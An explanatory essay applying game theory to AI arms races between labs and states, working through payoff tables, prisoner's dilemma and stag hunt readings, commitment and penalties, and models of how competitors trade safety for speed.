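# AI arms races and commitment: how rivals decide whether to race or hold back

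## What does each competitor in an AI race choose, and what does it want?

An AI arms race is a competition in which companies or states develop artificial intelligence faster, or less carefully, than they would if their rivals held back. The usual worry is that advanced AI could escape human control or cause some other catastrophe, and that haste makes this more likely. Researchers study these races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and decision theory, which concerns how a single person or organisation should choose under uncertainty. Restraint means developing AI more slowly or more safely than one could, or pausing altogether. Racing means developing it at full speed and accepting the added risk.

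On 20 January 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, discussed the pace of AI development at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis thought a "slightly slower pace" might be good for society but said it would take coordination, which is hard. Amodei, who expected human-level AI sooner than Hassabis did, replied, "I prefer your timelines." The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, pointed out that Amodei could slow down. Amodei said no, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they could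 work that out.

In a separate appearance that week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis to imagine that all the other big AI companies were willing to pause work on bigger models. Would he advocate a pause then? "I think so," Hassabis answered, in the account that New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes. (In July, as Semafor reported, he proposed a slowdown coordinated between the leading labs if testing uncovered major risks.)

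The widely repeated Davos remark that a slower pace "would be better for the world" came from Hassabis, according to transcripts from Digital Watch and the World Economic Forum. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* and the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, wrongly credit it to Amodei. The error makes little difference, since Amodei also said he wished there were five to ten years left.

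### The parts of the problem

The competitors in an AI race can be companies or states. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, so each company still sets its own speed. Most of the discussion about states concerns the United States and China.

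In Gan's model, each competing company divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, so speed and caution draw on the same resources. A company that races puts a large share into capability. Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler model in which two firms advance at the same constant pace and each decides only when to stop for good. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built but gives up the gains from further advances.

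The prize for leading makes stopping unattractive. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. In Gan's model, companies compete for commercial leadership, and those that arrive earlier have better odds of winning it. States compete for strategic control over a technology with military and economic uses.

The danger, unlike the prize, falls on everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Researchers usually express this danger as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month means about an 11 percent chance of disaster over a year. A company that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier, while its rivals bear part of the extra hazard.

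Competitors with the same preferences can behave differently depending on how quickly they learn what their rivals have done, because they cannot respond to a move they do not know about. A company might learn at once that its rival has stopped, or only months later. A government might announce a pause and carry on in secret.

### A table of four outcomes

A payoff table combines these parts by listing what each player gets from every combination of choices. Gan provides one for two countries in a second paper from November 2026, on how to verify AI restraint. In the game that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out, each country either pauses its capability research or advances it. That leaves four possible outcomes for any one country:

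- M, mutual restraint: both hold back.
- B, breakout: it races, openly or secretly, while the rival holds back.
- R, mutual race: both race.
- W, waiting: it holds back while the rival races.

Gan sets M = 2.5, B = 3.2, R = 1.0 and W = 0.6 for both countries. In the table below, the first number in each cell is country 1's payoff and the second is country 2's.

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
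|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Country 1 races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The numbers only illustrate the structure of the problem. They have no unit, and Gan says no evidence guides the values behind them. Gan calculates each payoff by multiplying the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the value of what the country then has, and subtracting what it spent. Survival counts for 1 and full control of the technology for another 4. Countries that make the same choice split control equally, and a country that breaks out takes all of it.

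| Outcome | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| B | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| W | 80% | 1 + 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Other risks of catastrophe would give other payoffs, possibly in a different order.

### Why both sides race

If country 2 restrains, country 1 gets 2.5 by restraining too and 3.2 by racing, so racing is better by 0.7. If country 2 races, country 1 gets 0.6 by restraining and 1.0 by racing, so racing is better by 0.4. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for country 1, meaning that it does better by racing whatever country 2 does.

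Country 2 faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1.0. If both had held back, each would have got 2.5.

Neither country has to misjudge the other for this to happen. The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Trusting the rival does not change the result either. If country 1 puts the chance that country 2 will restrain at *p*, racing beats restraint by 0.4 + 0.3*p* on average, which is positive for every *p*. Racing even becomes slightly more attractive as *p* rises, because country 1 gains more by breaking out when its rival restrains than by avoiding being left behind when its rival races. All of this assumes that country 1's decision has no bearing on country 2's.

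Mutual racing is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. If both countries hold back, either gains 0.7 by switching to racing. In a breakout, the country left waiting gains 0.4 by joining the race. If both race, either would lose 0.4 by switching to restraint, so neither does. An equilibrium is stable only in this sense, and it can be bad for every player, as this one is.

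### One round or many

So far, each country in Gan's table chooses once. The table covers a single "review block", meaning the decisions made at one public review date. A country that advances stays committed to advancing until the outcome, and the other side has no later round in which to retaliate.

Repeating the game can change the result. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row, and the players did not choose the selfish move every time. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, observed that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single one. He also described a strategy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls GRIM, that can sustain cooperation when nobody knows which round will be the last. A player using it holds back until the rival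 races once, then races in every later round.

Gan's payoffs show how this works. Say that after each round there is a probability *d* of another.

1. If both countries follow GRIM, each gets 2.5 in every round, worth 2.5/(1 − *d*) in expectation.
2. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 once and 1.0 in each later round, worth 3.2 + *d*/(1 − *d*).
3. Restraint is at least as good when *d* is at least (B − M)/(B − R), which is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

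With a one-in-three chance of meeting again, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Racing in every round is still an equilibrium too, so repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both countries know which round is the last, restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Both will race in the last round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. GRIM deters cheating because the rival can retaliate in later rounds. With AI, however, a breakout that gave one side a decisive lead, or caused a catastrophe, might leave no later round in which to retaliate.

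### Changing the payoffs in advance

A commitment is a step that removes or penalises some of one's own later options so that others can rely on what one will do. A promise alone does neither. If country 1 promises to restrain, and country 2 believes it and restrains, country 1 gets 3.2 by breaking the promise and only 2.5 by keeping it. Country 2 can see these payoffs in the table, so it has reason to doubt the promise.

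If both countries instead agree to an enforceable penalty of 0.8 on racing, the payoff from a breakout falls from 3.2 to 2.4 and that from a mutual race from 1.0 to 0.2. Restraint is now the dominant strategy because it gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, 2.5 against 2.4 if the rival holds back and 0.6 against 0.2 if the rival races.

Binding only oneself works less well. If country 1 makes restraint irrevocable, country 2 gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back, so it races and leaves country 1 with 0.6. If country 1 instead commits to hold back only if country 2 does, racing leads to a mutual race worth 1.0 to country 2, while holding back brings it 2.5. This works only if country 1 can find out what country 2 is doing in time to respond, and country 2 believes that it will respond. Amodei's remark at Davos about enforcement concerns these conditions. Gan's full model adds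 paid monitoring to the payoff table for the same reason.

### Three games with the same four outcomes

The players' choices depend heavily on the order of M, B, R and W. Three orders recur in work on AI races.

Gan's order, with B above M above R above W, makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker about two suspects held in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both kept silent than if they both confessed.

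In a stag hunt, *M* is the highest payoff and *W* the lowest. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone. Gan's table would become a stag hunt if *B*, the payoff from a breakout, were 2.2 instead of 3.2. Each country would then do best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual racing would both be equilibria. A country should still restrain only if it thinks the probability that its rival will restrain is above 4/7, about 57 percent. A country that put the probability at 50 percent would race, although both countries prefer mutual restraint.

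In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. B is again the highest payoff, followed by M, but W is now above R because a mutual race is so bad that a country would rather lose than join it. A weak penalty on racing can turn Gan's table into chicken. Subtracting 0.5 from the payoffs for racing lowers B to 2.7, still above M at 2.5, and R to 0.5, just below W at 0.6.

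| Game | Order of payoffs | If the rival restrains | If the rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | B > M > R > W | race | race | both race |
| Stag hunt | M highest, W lowest | restrain | race | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | B > M > W > R | race | restrain | one races while the other waits |

(Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both choose at random.)

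Companies in the same country compete mainly for commercial leadership, and their shared courts and regulators could impose a binding speed limit on all of them. States compete for strategic control, and no authority above them can enforce a deal. A government may therefore see more to gain from a breakout, and more to lose by waiting, than a company does.

The remarks at Davos fit more than one of these games. Transformer described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. But Hassabis's answer to Chang, taken at face value, suggests a stag hunt, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would prefer to keep going even if every rival had agreed to pause. Amodei's doubts about enforcement could mean that he expects the other side to be tempted to break out, or only that neither side could be sure of the other. An executive who intended to break out would also have good reason to praise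 a pause that everyone joined.

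## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous racing is and how much the winner gains. Gan defines the payoffs M, B, R and W in terms of both, so varying the danger while holding the prize fixed shows which game results at each level of danger.

### Four games from one set of formulas

Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the chance of catastrophe when neither country races, when one does and when both do. Y is what a country gains by surviving, apart from any control over the technology. Z is the value of full control, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is a country's share of it when both make the same choice. Racing costs c and pausing costs d, whether or not a catastrophe follows. The payoffs are then:

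- M = (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d
- B = (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c
- R = (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c
- W = (1 − p₁)Y − d

With Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = 0.5, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, as before, the risks alone decide the game:

| p₀, p₁, p₂ | M | B | R | W | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 40% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10%, 40%, 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Chicken |
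| 10%, 40%, 70% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

Only the top row comes from Gan, who assumes a prisoner's dilemma throughout. The other rows put different risks into the same formulas.

If the rival restrains, a country compares B with M, and racing is better only if p₁ is below 34 percent. If the rival races, the country compares R with W. With p₁ at 20 percent, joining the race is better if p₂ is below about 53 percent. In the top row, a country that joins recovers half of the control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the 40 percent risk, and loses 0.8 through extra costs and danger to its survival.

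In the stag hunt, the choice turns on trust. Let q be the probability that the rival will restrain. Restraint then brings 2.5q + 0.4(1 − q) on average, and racing brings 2.2q + 1.0(1 − q). Restraint is better when 0.3q is more than 0.6(1 − q), which means when q is above two thirds. (The 57 percent given earlier came from lowering B alone. A higher p₁ also makes waiting worse, because a rival racing alone is now more likely to destroy everyone.)

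### Does a second racer add to the danger?

The best-known formal case that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In its model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. One of them will be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. Countries that move at the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to x. If either speeds up, both suffer the same expected damage.

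Let D be that damage and G be how much more the first country gets than the second. If a country speeds up and its rival doesn't, the country's chance of winning rises by 0.5 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)G, but speeding up also causes D. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)G is larger than D, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. For example, if x were 0.2 and G were 10, the gain from speeding up would be 3, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium if D were above 3. Despite their title, Abraham and colleagues only work out when the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. They don't estimate G or D for the real race.

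Their model cannot produce chicken or a game in which restraint is always best, because racing is always the best reply to racing. Once the rival has sped up, both countries face D anyway, so speeding up too adds no danger and improves the odds of winning. In Gan's notation, this is close to assuming that p₁ equals p₂. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. It is hard to say whether they are. A single reckless project could lose control of its AI, but two projects in a close race would each have more reason to skip safety tests.

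The expected wait for AGI can also change the result. Abraham and colleagues extend the contest over many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive, and let both countries earn something from their existing AI until then. Suppose that speeding up against a restrained rival brings a net gain of 1 when AGI arrives, and that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. A country would then hold back if the slower pace earned it at least 0.11 more per round in the meantime. If the chance were 50 percent, the slower pace would have to earn it at least 1 more per round. A longer expected wait therefore makes restraint easier, provided that moving slowly earns more in the meantime. If the faster developer also has better products to sell, its interim earnings are another reason to race.

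### How bad is catastrophe compared with winning?

People who reject the prisoner's dilemma reading point to the size of the possible loss. A world in which nobody builds superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) can be counted as zero, winning the race as a gain of V and catastrophe as a loss of L. If the rival holds back, racing is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is below V/(V + L). That threshold is 10 percent for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent for someone who thinks it is ninety-nine times as bad.

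Gan assumes a much smaller loss from catastrophe relative to the gain from a breakout. Leaving aside costs and the risk under mutual restraint, a breakout raises what a country has from 3 to 5, and a catastrophe lowers it to 0. The loss is only one and a half times the gain, so a breakout is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is below 40 percent. People who agree on that probability can therefore disagree about which game the race is if they weigh disaster differently. A leader who hopes that AI will cure ageing in time to save them may also weigh disaster differently from the country as a whole.

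The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. Fear of a Chinese victory, however well founded, cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't affect what a country should do when China holds back. But the worse losing would be, the more a country must trust its rival before holding back. If holding back while the rival races were worth −2 in the stag hunt above, instead of 0.4, a country would hold back only if it were at least 91 percent sure that its rival would too.

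*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. The central variable is C, the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause only if the other pauses. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

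A symmetrical table leaves out a situation that can arise between unequal states. Suppose that C is 2 and that the leading state would win 90 percent of the time if both moved at the same pace. The leader then does best by pausing even if its rival races, because it still has a 67 percent chance of winning and avoids the danger created by its own racing. The trailing state does best by racing, which raises its chance from 10 to 33 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". A "pause" in their model is evidently more of a slowdown, since a state can pause and still win.

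They argue that governments and the public increasingly see the cost as high. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which had over 30,000 signatories, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This is good evidence of growing worry, but much weaker evidence that any government puts C above 1.6.

### What does the winner get?

Both the benefits of winning the race and its dangers are uncertain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs they think advocates of racing have in mind: 3 if both sides hold back, 4 for racing alone, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff when both race to 1, because haste leaves less time for safety research and for society to adapt, and makes nuclear conflict more likely. They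 also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because being ahead might not bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Rivals might be only slightly behind, steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is correct only in the narrow sense that racing is no longer always better than restraint. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint now both yield 3, but if the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint 0. A country with the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look at the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but the order causes this problem, because racing never ranks below restraint.

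Their arguments support a bigger change than the one they make. They deduct for the extra danger only when both sides race, but a country racing alone also leaves itself less time for safety. Any deduction for that would take the breakout payoff below 3 and turn the game into a stag hunt.

Gan's result also depends on the size of the prize. If a breakout secured three quarters of the control and left a quarter to the country that waited, then at the original risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, B would fall from 3.2 to 2.4 and W would rise from 0.6 to 1.4. Restraint would then be best whatever the rival did. Critics writing for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, point out that AI knowledge leaks and others copy it quickly, which is a reason to expect some sharing of this kind. However, an AI that rapidly improved itself might open a gap that nobody could close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum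 reply that such speed would also make it harder for the leader to keep control of the AI, so p₁ would rise along with the prize.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the opposite assumption. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this advantage makes a race dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would threaten the state that built it. The few people in charge of the system could also overturn their own government, so an American victory might end American democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

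Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want security more than conquest. On that assumption, a state has no reason to build superintelligence if its rival holds back, so the game is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing while the rival holds back, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the rival races. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. They infer that inspection could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

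In another example from the same paper, Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would race. It is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Both examples are stag hunts, so we learn little about how easy the race would be to stop by showing that it is a stag hunt.

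The assumption about security is the most open to doubt. A government that valued dominance for its own sake could again face a prisoner's dilemma, and leaders who expected to hold the new power themselves might not see its concentration as a drawback.

Some advocates treat the risk of misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a reason to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds it unclear how racing would reduce that risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who urged the United States in 2024 to build superintelligence first, seemed to assume that China would not start a war to prevent this. He also seemed to assume that the United States could then impose its safety rules on China, or overthrow the Chinese regime with acceptable losses.

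### Is there a race at all?

All these models start with two sides that are able and perhaps willing to race. Some researchers think this already assumes too much. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, said the "AI arms race" narrative was mistaken about the risks and added new ones.

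Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made a more factual argument in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. One of his co-authors gives details in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 refers only to exploring paths towards general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

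American companies also gain from the story. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. How plausible this is depends on the game. In a stag hunt, a government that keeps hearing that its rival is racing will lower q, its estimate of the chance that the rival holds back, and will race too once q falls below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing may itself provoke the rival. In a prisoner's dilemma, the government would have raced anyway, so the talk would make little difference.

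There are good replies to the factual argument. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves said in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they are pursuing AGI. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's Eddie Wu announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and that the American Enterprise Institute used the announcement to argue against a moratorium.

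China's modest spending may also reflect a shortage of chips and money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. A country in that position might well race once it had enough of both. China's current plans are therefore better evidence of whether it is racing now than of what it would do if the United States paused.

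### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Both Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues assume that the two countries assess the danger in the same way, and leave differences to future work. Gan's formulas show that when assessments differ, one confident country can be enough to start a race. Suppose a confident country estimates the risks at 10, 20 and 40 percent. It believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. A more worried country estimates them at 10, 40 and 40 percent and believes it is in a stag hunt. If it knows what its rival thinks, it expects a payoff of 1.0 from joining the race and 0.4 from waiting, so it joins.

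If the worried country put the risk from a mutual race at 70 percent instead of 40, it would expect a payoff of only 0.1 from joining and would wait. Control would then go to the country that took the danger less seriously.

Two worried countries can also race each other. Suppose both estimate the risks at 10, 40 and 40 percent, but neither knows the other's estimate. Each sees a 40 percent chance that its rival is a confident country, which is certain to race. Each can then be at most 60 percent sure that its rival will hold back. It needs to be two-thirds sure to hold back itself, so both race.

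If evidence about the danger convinced the confident country that p₁ was above 34 percent, it would no longer want to break out. But a government that wants its rival to stop has a reason to exaggerate the danger, and the rival knows this. It also wouldn't be enough for each country to change its mind privately, because each has to know that the other has changed its mind too. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they can use such common knowledge to coordinate.

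## Why would developers race towards a disaster that would hurt them too?

The payoff tables give each competitor only two choices, but most developers can also trade a little safety for a little speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up if all of them could make that trade.

### Trading safety for speed

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

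A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both then choose the same level of safety and have equal chances of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, two things happen:

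1. It wins in an extra 1 percent of cases. Losing was worth nothing to it, and winning is worth s, the chance that its AI is safe. It gains 0.01s.
2. In the 50 percent of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now 1 percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. It loses 0.005.

A team therefore gains by lowering safety as long as s is above 0.5. Both teams stop at 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half what it would be if both chose complete safety.

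Both teams want to avoid a disaster, but a team's own carelessness hurts it only when it would have won anyway. Otherwise, carelessness either changes nothing or gives the team a chance of success it would not have had.

In general, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. In the example, halving enmity or doubling μ would raise safety to 1 and remove the danger. Doubling μ gives skill more weight, because dropping all precautions adds at most 1 point to a team's score, which changes the winner less often when capabilities range over 2 points instead of 1. Having five teams instead of two would lower safety to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster to 80 percent, because each team would have won anyway in only a fifth of cases.

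Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They see less room to change μ, which depends mainly on the technology, although researchers could favour approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

### Why knowing more about rivals can add danger

The danger in this model is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is. If each of the two teams in the example learns its own capability, x, but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of x/2. A team with the highest possible capability still chooses 0.5, but every weaker team chooses less, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

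If both teams' capabilities are public, a larger lead lets the leader choose a higher level of safety. Say the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses safety s. The other team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − 0.2. With an enmity of 1, overtaking is better than losing whenever s is above 0.2, so the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead. With an enmity of 0.5, losing is worth 0.5s to the other team, so overtaking is better only when s is above 0.4, and the leader can keep its safety at 0.4.

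The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Weight of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know neither capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the third row, a winner that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if that capability is below 2. Since the more capable team always wins, this happens only when both teams are below 2, which has a 25 percent chance. When capabilities are public, the leader skimps whenever its lead is below 1, which has a 44 percent chance. The last row shows that public information can be safer when enmity is lower and skill counts for less.

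Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers knew almost nothing, because nobody could say how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Companies that sell AI can now compare their models directly, though each can still keep its unreleased models secret.

In this model, even a tiny lead in score decides the race, which is unrealistic. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a version with two states. A decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a lead improves the odds of winning. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. If m is infinite, the more capable state always wins, as in the model without luck.

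The danger usually rises with m, because cutting corners is pointless if a small lead hardly matters. In the worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information about capabilities is more dangerous than private information only if m is above about 6. Public information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. Luck mainly weakens the temptation to cut safety in a close race, so public information makes the race safer overall when luck matters enough.

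Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when nobody knows which approach will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and spent heavily to build one first. If AI follows the same course, the race will become more dangerous as developers learn what reliably produces progress.

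Other cases show that information about a rival's progress can either discourage a race or encourage one. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to support the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that America was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly demonstrated what the Soviet Union could do, and it set off a race because the United States was close behind.

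These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. The American missile programme was based on a false estimate, whereas the states in the model judge their chances correctly. The space race carried little risk of a disaster that would harm both sides.

So far only the winner's precautions have mattered, but a state that loses the race may also run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this risk makes both states less careful. If the two states' precautions count equally, safety in the first two-team example falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. Each state controls only half of the danger, so its own caution protects it less.

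### Impatience, shared danger and the prize

Gan's model of competing AI companies covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Slower capability research usually makes the period safer because safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most capable systems arrive.

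Gan measures a lab's eagerness to race by how much another month of delay must reduce the total hazard for the lab to agree to wait. With three labs, this measure has three parts.

Before a lab will delay by a month, the delay must reduce the hazard by 0.75 percentage points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points, because a payoff that comes a month later is worth 0.25 percent less. The other 0.50 points arise because a catastrophe would wipe out what all three labs have at stake, but each lab counts only its own loss. The required reduction is therefore three times what it would be if the lab counted all three losses.

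The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points. A lab that arrives a month later is less likely to become the commercial leader, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. That figure triples too, because the lab counts only a third of the harm.

A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3 points. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough, because all the labs slow down together and none falls behind.

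| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing labs with no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Racing labs that count all the harm they add | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the blame depends on which cause one removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs already count all the harm they add, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33 to 6 percent, which closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. When Gan assumes a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent, and the harm that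 labs impose on each other explains more of the gap than the contest does.

Gan assumes the 18 months and the 75 percent, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and only the 69 months is a result of the model. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that share. The contest therefore has to account for any haste that impatience and shared danger cannot explain, so its importance is partly built into the model's assumptions.

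This conclusion also depends on thinking that full speed is very dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12 percent, impatience and shared danger would be enough to push labs past the assumed research share. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

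The common rule in the table is close to a pause. Labs can finish in 69 months with so little research only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Computing power would then grow almost 3,000-fold over that period, and investors probably would not pay for that while progress was nearly at a standstill. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best version would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

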